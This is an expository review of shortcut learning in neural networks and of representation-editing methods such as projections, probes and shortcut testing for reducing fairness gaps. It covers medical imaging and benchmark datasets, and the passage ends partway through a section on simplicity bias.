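# Shortcut learning in neural networks and whether changing learned representations can reduce fairness gaps

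## Background: representations, groups and fairness gaps

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network bases its predictions on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens instead of signs of the disease. If such a cue works better for some groups of people than for others, the network makes more mistakes about the others. One family of remedies tries to change the network's representations, the numbers that describe each input inside it, so that the cue is removed or matters less. The aim is to make error rates more equal across groups, so that a hospital's model, for example, misses disease no more often in women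 than in men.

### From input to prediction

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input $x$ (an image, a sentence, a row of a table) into a list of $m$ numbers, $z = f(x)$, called the representation. In ResNet-50, a standard image network used throughout this literature, $m$ is 2,048. The other part, a single linear layer, computes one score per class, $Wz + b$. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant. A fixed function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the prediction depends on whether $w^\top z + b$ is above or below zero.

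A linear layer can only draw straight boundaries, so the encoder has to arrange the inputs in a way that makes a straight boundary enough. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe this as the real function of a deep network. The layers put the information in the pixels into a usable form, but they cannot add to it. Similarly, a photograph of a lion contains the same information as a printout of the file's bytes, but the photograph is more useful to a person on the savannah.

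Standard training sets all the weights, in both parts, by minimising the average error over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. Researchers call the procedure empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. If the data fall into groups, the same average equals $\sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is a group's share of the data and $L_g$ is its own average loss, so a group with one per cent of the examples gets one per cent of the weight in the average. The formula places no constraint on which features the network uses or how its mistakes are distributed among groups.

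### Directions, projections and probes

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, so that each bird photograph is a point on a sheet of paper. The horizontal position is +1 if the bird is in front of water and −1 if it is in front of land. The vertical position is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The last layer gives the horizontal number a weight of 2 and the vertical number a weight of 1, and a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on water scores 3 and a landbird on land scores −3, both correct. A waterbird on land scores −1 and a landbird on water scores +1, both wrong. If 95% of the photographs show birds in front of their usual background, this classifier is 95% accurate but misclassifies every bird in the other 5%.

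The horizontal axis is the background *direction*: a line along which one property varies. In a real network it need not match any single coordinate and can run at a slant through hundreds of them. Several directions together span a *subspace*. A *projection* drops every point straight onto a smaller subspace, and projecting away a direction $u$ of length one means computing

$$Pz = z - (u^\top z)\,u$$

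On the sheet of paper, the projection moves the points sideways until they all lie on the vertical axis. The last layer, with its weights unchanged, now scores every waterbird +1 and every landbird −1, so it classifies all four kinds of photograph correctly. The projection that removes several perpendicular directions is $P = I - UU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions. A mask that keeps some coordinates and sets the rest to zero is a special case. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mask and trains the encoder at the same time, so that information about the group collects in the coordinates that the mask discards.

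In the picture, projecting away the background direction leaves the bird direction intact because the two are at right angles. If the angle between them were 60 degrees, the projection would leave 87% of the bird direction's length, and at 10 degrees it would leave 17%. How much performance on the task drops depends on this angle, which has to be measured.

A *linear probe* is the usual way to find out what a representation contains. Alain and Bengio freeze the network and fit a separate linear classifier to the numbers at some layer. They mostly probed for the classes that the network was built to predict, and in a ResNet-50 the probe's error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A probe can also be trained to predict sex or race. High accuracy then means that a straight boundary separates the groups in that representation, but not that the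 last layer uses this information. In the bird example, weights of 0 and 1 would ignore the background, yet a probe would still predict the background without error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* about X-ray models whose representations encode patients' demographics.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for a group attribute such as sex, each taking the values 0 and 1. Two definitions of fair prediction dominate the field. *Demographic parity* requires that both groups receive the positive prediction equally often:

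$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

*Equalised odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement, requires equality among people with the same true label:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

If the condition holds only for $y = 1$, the classifier satisfies the weaker *equal opportunity*.

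If 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another would repay, a perfect predictor approves exactly those applicants. It satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. A lender who approves 50 from each group satisfies demographic parity, but has to reject at least ten people in the first group who would have repaid and accept at least ten in the second who will not. Hardt and colleagues make this objection and add that demographic parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This matters for work on representations because if a representation is statistically independent of the group, every prediction computed from it alone satisfies demographic parity, but error rates can still differ between groups.

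In this report, a *fairness gap* is a difference in an error rate between groups of people. Yang and colleagues use the error that would hurt a patient. They compare across groups how often a model that looks for a disease misses it, and how often a model that predicts "No Finding" labels a sick patient as healthy.

Research on robustness reports *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, rather than the gap between groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every pairing of a label with an attribute, such as "blond and male". When the attribute describes people, the group accuracies are the rates that equalised odds compares. For example, if "blond" is the positive label, accuracy among blond men is the true positive rate for men. But if accuracy for two groups goes from 90% and 60% to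 95% and 65%, the worst group gains and the gap stays at 30 points. If it instead goes to 60% and 60%, the gap closes but neither group gains. The fairness definitions do not rule out this levelling down. For instance, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalised odds.

### The recurring datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear in front of the matching scenery, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A method that raises accuracy on images of waterbirds on land has weakened a shortcut, but the dataset contains no people, so this does not yet show an improvement in fairness.

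MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" appear so often in the contradictions that a model can use them as a shortcut. The groups are defined by the correct answer and whether the second sentence contains such a word, so they are not groups of people either. The rarest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains such a word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

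CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled with 40 yes/no attributes, according to *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026). The usual robustness task is to predict whether the hair is blond, with gender as the attribute. Some fairness work instead predicts "smiling" or "attractive" from the same faces, so accuracies are not comparable across these tasks.

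CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, each labeled as toxic or neutral and marked with which of eight identities it mentions, such as female, Black, Muslim and LGBT. A group here is a set of comments that mention a given identity, regardless of who wrote them.

Bias in Bios is a dataset of roughly 400,000 short biographies from the web, and the task is to predict which of 28 occupations each person has. Gender is the group attribute, and it is closely correlated with some occupations, such as nurse and surgeon.

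Adult is a tabular dataset of 48,842 records from the 1994 US Census, used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. According to *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), 66.9% of the people in it are men and 85.4% are white. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), an ordinary ensemble of decision trees reaches 87.5% accuracy on Adult, with a demographic parity gap of 9.5 points between white and non-white people.

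The two chest X-ray collections come from different hospitals, so they can be used to test whether a result found at one hospital holds at another. MIMIC-CXR has 357,167 images from Boston, of which 15.6% are of Black patients and 39.8% are labeled "No Finding". CheXpert has 222,792 images from Stanford, of which 5.4% are of Black patients and 10.0% are labeled "No Finding".

### What an average can hide

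Kirichenko and colleagues used standard training on the four robustness benchmarks, with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text.

| Dataset | Each group combines | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| CelebA | hair colour and gender | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| CivilComments | toxicity and an identity mentioned | 92.1 | 55.6 |
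| MultiNLI | relation between sentences and negation | 82.8 | 65.9 |

On CelebA, the classifier is correct on about 95% of faces overall but slightly under 50% in its worst group. Errors in rare groups barely affect the average because those groups are so small. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, count 180 blond men among the 19,962 test images, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

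The small numbers also make worst-group accuracy a noisy measure. With 180 test images and an accuracy near 47%, sampling alone gives a standard error of almost four percentage points. Training details matter even more. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network on Waterbirds until it fitted every training image. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, within a point of the figure in the table, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 15 points below the table's figure. The size of an improvement "over standard training" can therefore depend on how well researchers tuned the standard training.

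### The argument in six steps

The argument for changing representations is often condensed. For example, Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026) argues in *Fairness is Not Flat* that shortcuts are low-dimensional, that they cause demographic bias, and that deleting them pushes the network towards better features. The full argument has six steps, and each needs separate evidence because the early ones can be true while a later one fails.

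1. Training favours simple features. When an easy cue and a harder one both predict the label, minimising the average error tends to produce a network that leans on the easy one.
2. Relying on them makes errors unequal. The cue breaks down more often in some groups than in others, and the mistakes collect there.
3. The shortcut sits in a small, identifiable part of the representation. A few directions carry it, and a probe or some similar tool can find them.
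4. It is possible to change that part without losing task information. This requires that the core feature, the one that bears on the task itself, does not lie along the same directions.
5. The classifier then errs more equally. This does not follow from the first four steps alone, since a gap can have other causes, such as too few examples of one group or worse labels for it.
6. The improvement holds in new data. A model whose gap closed on patients in Boston has to keep it closed on patients at Stanford, where the mix of people and diseases is different.

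## What counts as a shortcut and how it makes errors unequal

Many features predict a label without being shortcuts, so the claim that shortcuts make errors unequal depends on how "shortcut" is defined. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the concept its current form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They collected failures that researchers had discussed under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", and argued that these were symptoms of the same problem.

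"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies decision rules by the data on which they work. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, but it fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data. In one example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training images, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had used position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, because the moons were smaller. No test on images with that arrangement could have shown which rule the network had learned.

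The pneumonia classifier from the previous section had a similar problem. The metal token on an X-ray identified the hospital, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone.

This definition leaves two gaps when applied to fairness. It does not settle which rule is the intended one, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "in the eye of the beholder", and it does not mention groups of people.

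### Features of the disease and features of the group

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, bring groups in by dividing the input into two parts. $X_Z$ stands for the features that the patient's true condition $Z$ causes, and $X_A$ for the features that the group attribute $A$ causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ is the lesion and $X_A$ is the colour of the skin. The label $Y$ records the condition, possibly with mistakes. The data are unbiased if

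$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

This means that skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion's appearance is known. If the equation fails, a network can lower its training error by using group features, even without being given patients' group labels. A better model does not solve this, because a model that made no errors on biased data would reproduce the bias.

The equation can fail in three basic ways, and *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives medical examples of each.

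Groups can differ in how the condition looks, so that $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$ depends on $A$. Suppose doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound early in the disease, while doctors elsewhere refer them late. The same disease then looks milder in scans from the early-referral region. A faint sign is stronger evidence of disease there, so a network can predict more accurately by recognising the region, for example from artefacts left by local scanners.

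Groups can also differ in how common the condition is, so that $P(Z \mid A)$ depends on $A$. Suppose a mark appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it. If 30% of a group have the disease, a group member with the mark has a $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, or 63%, chance of having the disease. If only 10% of the group have the disease, the chance is $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or 31%. Knowing the group therefore changes the probability by a factor of about two. *No Fair Lunch* gives an example in which the task is to predict biopsy results from images of skin lesions, and unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common the disease seems to be in each racial group.

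Finally, the labels can follow different standards, so that $P(Y \mid Z, A)$ depends on $A$. Builders of large X-ray collections often generate labels by running software over radiologists' reports. If the software is more accurate on English reports than on Spanish ones, patients with the same disease receive different labels. A network can then predict the labelling mistakes from traits of the scanners used in Spanish-speaking areas.

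### Risk factors, proxies and leaks

When the equation fails, group features are useful, but the reason may be legitimate. Jones and colleagues pair each of their unfair examples with a legitimate counterpart. In the legitimate cases, breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs, and Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people. Doctors also consider a patient's age when they choose between osteoporosis and similar diseases, so two patients with similar scans can properly receive different diagnoses. The two cases in each pair have causal structures that no one can distinguish from observational data alone, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data came about.

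Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased hospital where the model will work and ask whether group and label would still be linked there. If so, the group feature is a risk factor, and a model that ignores it predicts worse. If not, the feature is a shortcut. This distinction also underlies the proof by Jones and colleagues, discussed later, that a group-independent representation cannot improve accuracy when the test data resemble the training data.

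A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about the group, whether or not it helps with the task. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When they changed how strongly race correlated with age or sex in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The networks apparently recognised age and sex and used them to predict race. Predicting race from a list of patients' other illnesses, without images, gave an AUC of 0.62. So a network may be able to infer the group from many ordinary medical features, some of which can be core features for the disease.

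A *data leak* is a mistake in how researchers build or split a dataset that gives the model information it will not have in use. The ultrasound data from one hospital contained 51,640 examinations of 30,762 patients. If the same patient's examinations had been in both the training and test sets, a network could have scored well by recognising the patient. Duffy and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of a patient's videos in the same set. Unlike a leak, a shortcut can remain even when the data are split correctly, because the misleading association is present in both sets.

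### Three difficult cases

Chest drains are a standard example of a shortcut. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so images with a drain mostly show patients who have the condition. But the patients who most need a diagnosis do not have a drain yet. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, list drains among the features that diagnostic models have relied on, along with text markers on X-rays and surgical markings on skin. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, also lists rulers and the model of the scanner.

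The causal definition has to be stretched to fit this case, because the "group" must be treated patients, and the disease leads to group membership instead of the group affecting the disease. But the test still gives the right answer. A drain makes the label more certain even when the lung is hard to read, so the equation fails, and the association disappears in a clinic that takes X-rays before treatment. The drain is also close to a leak, because it is a consequence of the diagnosis the model is supposed to make. If one group of patients gets its first X-ray before treatment more often than another, the model will miss more cases in that group.

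Patient age, by contrast, is a risk factor for heart disease rather than a shortcut. Older people have more heart disease, so signs of age in an image add information and the equation fails, but the association will hold in almost any hospital. The definition Achara and colleagues use, cues "unrelated to task semantics", would also exclude age.

A model's use of a real risk factor, such as age, can still do harm. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that a model may give such a factor too much weight and clinical evidence too little. If the factor is age, the model would then miss heart disease in young patients. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute such as age that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, where the user decides what "considerably"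 means. Under this definition, part of a model's use of age can be legitimate and the rest a shortcut.

Skin tone in images of lesions is the hardest of the three cases. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, so skin tone is partly a risk factor. But if access to clinics also distorts the apparent rates, skin tone carries a false association as well as a true one. Classifying it as a good or bad feature can't separate the two. The right weight for skin tone depends on the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and estimating it requires data or medical knowledge from outside the training set.

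### How a shortcut produces a gap

A shortcut leads to a fairness gap if it is more reliable in one group than in another. Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the data and group B the rest. A cue matches the correct label for 95% of group A and 60% of group B, while a core feature gives the right answer for 88% of each group. Among 1,000 people, the possible rules perform as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy in A (%) | Accuracy in B (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) | Errors in A | Errors in B |
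|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Follow the core feature | 88 | 88 | 88 | 0 | 108 | 12 |
| Cue for A, core feature for B | 95 | 88 | 94.3 | 7 | 45 | 12 |

If the model can use only the cue or the core feature, and training counts every mistake equally, the model will learn the cue, because it causes 85 mistakes and the core feature causes 120. Group B is a tenth of the population but receives almost half of those 85 mistakes. Switching to the core feature would prevent 28 mistakes in group B but add 63 in group A, so the overall error rate would rise.

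The choice depends on group sizes, because the cue has the higher average accuracy only as long as A makes up more than 80% of the data. If the hospital then uses the model where half of the patients belong to B, the cue's accuracy falls to 77.5%, while the core feature's stays at 88%. If the cue had matched the label for 91.5% of patients in each group, it would have been just as much of a shortcut, but there would have been no accuracy gap between the groups.

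The last row is possible only if the network can recognise the group. In this example, a model that uses group information has a higher average accuracy than either single rule and misclassifies no more people in B than the core feature does. It leaves a gap of 7 points, entirely because it does better in A. So a gap of zero is not always the best result for the disadvantaged group, and hiding group membership from the network does not always help them. The advantage in A depends on the cue continuing to work there.

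### Gaps without an obvious shortcut

Different base rates are enough to create a gap between groups. For example, a mark might appear in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and a classifier that knows each patient's group might diagnose disease whenever its probability exceeds one half. In a group where 30% are sick, patients with the mark have a 63% probability of disease, so the classifier diagnoses all of them. In a group where 10% are sick, the probability is 31% even with the mark, so it diagnoses nobody. It therefore finds 80% of the sick patients in the first group and none in the second, although its probabilities are correct and it minimises mistakes in both. Diagnosing everyone with the mark would find 80% of the sick patients in each group, but accuracy in the second group would drop from 90% to 80%.

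Wrong labels have a less predictable effect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports an experiment on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a group attribute. Researchers relabeled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then compared disease classifiers trained on these labels with classifiers trained on the original ones. The outcome depended on group separability, meaning how accurately a network can predict the group from the image. Separability, measured by AUC, ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in the MIMIC chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabeled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy.

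A simple identity explains the pattern:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The prediction for an image is an average of the rules for each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If the image hardly reveals the group, the weights are the same for everyone, and the correct labels from the larger group dilute the wrong ones. If the image clearly reveals the group, the network can learn a separate rule for the mislabeled patients that wrongly classifies them as healthy.

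A group can also be harder to classify. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied this with groups of equal size. They trained a separate model on each group and used the difference in test accuracy, $\tilde d$, to measure how much harder one group is. Then they trained a single model on both groups and measured the difference again, $d$. The ratio $k = d/\tilde d$ exceeds 1 when training the groups together widens the gap.

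In a controlled version, the groups were pairs of classes of small photographs from CIFAR-100. The easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard one of medium-sized mammals and carnivores. A ResNet-18 reached perfect training accuracy on both groups, but its test accuracy was lower on the hard one. Across 30 such tasks, $k$ was about 1.19 for this network, so joint training made the gap roughly a fifth larger. For LeNet, a much older and simpler network, $k$ was 0.84, so joint training narrowed the gap. This is not much of an advantage, since the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall and may have performed badly on both groups.

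Bell and Sagun found the same effect with photographs of people. On FairFace, a set of faces annotated with perceived race and age, they equalised the number of images per racial group and matched the age distributions. A ResNet-18 trained on all groups together to estimate age was least accurate on faces annotated as Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than between models trained separately on each group. For faces annotated as white, joint training narrowed the gaps. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects, joint training also widened the gaps between the poorest quarter of households and the others, but the evidence is weaker because the mix of objects differed between income groups.

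Balancing group sizes and labels removes the most obvious shortcuts but does not rule out unlabeled ones, such as lighting that happens to go with age in one group. The experiment does show that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. Unequal numbers can even help, since adding Black-annotated faces until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others reduced its disadvantage. Showing the existing faces twice as often also helped, but less.

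### A model in which the causes can be separated

Real datasets mix all these causes together. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, therefore built an artificial population for which they could calculate the accuracy of each group. Each group is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a straight boundary assigns the labels within each cloud. A single linear classifier then learns from both groups. Six quantities can produce a gap:

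- the share of the data that comes from each group
- the spread of each cloud
- how common each label is within a group
- how strongly the label goes together with the direction that separates the groups
- how similar the two groups' labelling rules are
- the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions

If two groups follow different labeling rules, a single linear classifier cannot classify everyone correctly, so an accuracy gap is expected. But gaps also appear when both groups follow the same rule and the classifier could in principle learn it. This happens when the groups differ in size and the label is correlated with the direction between them, and the effect is stronger when data are scarce. Gaps also appear between groups of equal size if one group's examples are more spread out than the other's. A group with only 10% of the examples can even have the higher accuracy if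 its examples are tightly clustered enough, because a tight cluster takes fewer examples to describe.

In this model, training a separate classifier for each group tends to make results worse for the smaller group, as long as the two rules are similar and the dataset is not too small. The smaller group benefits from what a shared classifier learns about the larger one, and separate training removes that benefit. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each group has its own classifier but a penalty keeps the two sets of weights close together.

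The size of a gap also depends on when training stops. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) calculated how a linear classifier changes during training on a similar population. Early on, it favours groups in which one label is much more common than the other. Later it favours groups with a larger spread, and finally the size of the groups matters most. A developer who stops training early may therefore see a gap in the opposite direction from the final one.

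The same calculation shows a shortcut appearing and fading. In one case, the two groups follow the same rule and are equal in size and spread, but telling the groups apart is enough to get 90% of the labels right. Learning time is proportional to $1/(v+\Delta)$ for this cue and to $1/\Delta$ for the correct rule, where $v$ measures the distance between the groups and $\Delta$ their spread. With the values that Jain and colleagues chose, $v = 16$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the classifier learns the cue 161 times faster. It later abandons the cue almost completely, but in this population the correct rule makes no mistakes and the classifier never runs out of new examples. In the worked example above, the core feature is less accurate on average than the cue, so longer training would not remove the shortcut.

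### Testing whether a gap comes from a shortcut

A fairness gap can have many causes, so finding a gap does not show that a model uses a shortcut. A probe that recovers the group from the model's representation does not show it either. Brown and colleagues developed a more direct test, called shortcut testing, in which they vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and observe whether the fairness gap changes with it.

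Their main example is a network that detects effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They added a second output to the encoder to predict the patient's age, and trained both outputs together. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the encoder by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more clearly, and a negative one makes it represent age less clearly. They trained 125 versions of the model, using 25 factors with five random starting points for each.

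For each version, they froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe to predict age. The probe's error indicates how much age information the encoder holds, on a scale from 6.4 years, the average error of a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, the error from always guessing the mean age. To measure unfairness, they estimated $s$, the rate at which the true positive and false positive rates change with age. These rates change by a factor of $e^{10s}$ per decade of life, so an $s$ of 0.01 means a change of about 10% per decade. They then tested whether versions with less age information also have a smaller $s$.

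In the original data, effusion patients were on average about three years older than the others, and the correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was weak but statistically significant, at −0.22, so models that encoded age less clearly tended to be fairer. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when Brown and colleagues removed examples until the age difference was 11 years, and it was no longer significant when they balanced the ages. We would expect these results if the test detects shortcuts.

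The same experiment shows why encoding alone is a poor guide to fairness. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with probes off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on skewed data. A later section covers how encoding relates to fairness gaps when a model moves to another hospital.

Two further applications gave different results. In a model that detects an enlarged heart on CheXpert images, versions that encoded race more strongly were less fair between Black and white patients, and some of the fairer versions performed as well as the original. In a model for skin conditions, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change this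 gap. Brown and colleagues conclude that the gap probably has another cause, and suggest that such gaps can come from conditions that look different across groups, poorer labels or missing data.

A small shortcut effect in the acne model remains possible. Its correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) for the effusion model with the original data, although the two p-values fall on either side of the conventional threshold. The test can detect a dependence but doesn't measure how much of the gap it explains. Forcing out age information can also damage features that the model needs to detect the disease, which could itself change the gap. Brown and colleagues excluded X-ray models with an AUC below 0.8, but lowering the age encoding in the effusion model still reduced its accuracy somewhat.

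## Why training favours simple features

Step 1 of the argument is that training favours easy cues over harder features. In the previous section's worked example, the cue was also more accurate on average, and that accuracy was enough to explain why a model would use it. Ease of learning is a separate cause when the network relies on the shortcut even though the core feature predicts at least as well.

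### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. To vary them independently, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers per example, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it at most that often. They multiplied each number by its own amplification factor, placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to form the input. Increasing a feature's amplification makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

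Some reliance on the shortcut is correct here, because two imperfect features can predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units.

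A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a similar result. In a linear network, amplification does not change which feature has more influence. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In a network of these units, the feature with the larger product $a\mu$ has more influence, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, $\mu$ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive shortcut has more influence once its amplification is 24% larger than the other feature's. The proof uses several approximations, and the two features' influence first differs in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The proof gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

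The experiments with images are more direct. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on these birds. Because the researchers changed availability themselves, this is better evidence that availability causes errors than a correlation between easy features and errors would be.

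### Extreme simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers had long explained why neural networks do well on new data by pointing to their tendency to learn simple rules, called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that this tendency can also be harmful. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature. Their simplest feature needs only one threshold, while their most complex ones need six because the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line.

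Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a dataset in which the simple feature could predict 95% of labels and each of the complex features could predict all of them. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the examples, but shuffling all the complex features had no effect. The same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the simple feature, so they could learn the complex ones. In another dataset, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

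Networks trained on natural images usually don't rely on a single simple feature. A network that used only the background on Waterbirds would misclassify every bird in the worst group, but standard networks classify most of them correctly.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proposed a mechanism. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $f$ be the network's score. The *margin* $m = yf$ is positive if the prediction is right, and larger if the network is more confident. With the usual logarithmic loss, an example's influence on the next change to the weights is proportional to

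$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Under logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a shortcut classifies an example confidently, the example therefore contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature *starves* another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network wide enough to treat as a linear function of its weights.

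Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, adds the penalty $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat y\|^2$ to the loss, where $\hat y$ contains the network's scores on the training examples and $c$ sets the strength. The penalty discourages high confidence, so examples keep contributing to training. They tested it on digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Both results needed careful tuning. They used the test data to choose settings for the digit experiment, and the CelebA version had four settings to tune.

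The penalty did not stop the network from learning the shortcut. When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digits and left only the colour, the penalised network still predicted from colour, but less confidently than the standard one. When the digits were present, their shape could therefore outweigh the colour. The researchers compare this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm as long as the reader also learns chess. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that would not carry over to new data.

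Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, replaced these made-to-order features with a definition that applies to any dataset. A network shows their form of simplicity bias if there is a projection $P$ onto a small subspace of the inputs such that

$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x)$$

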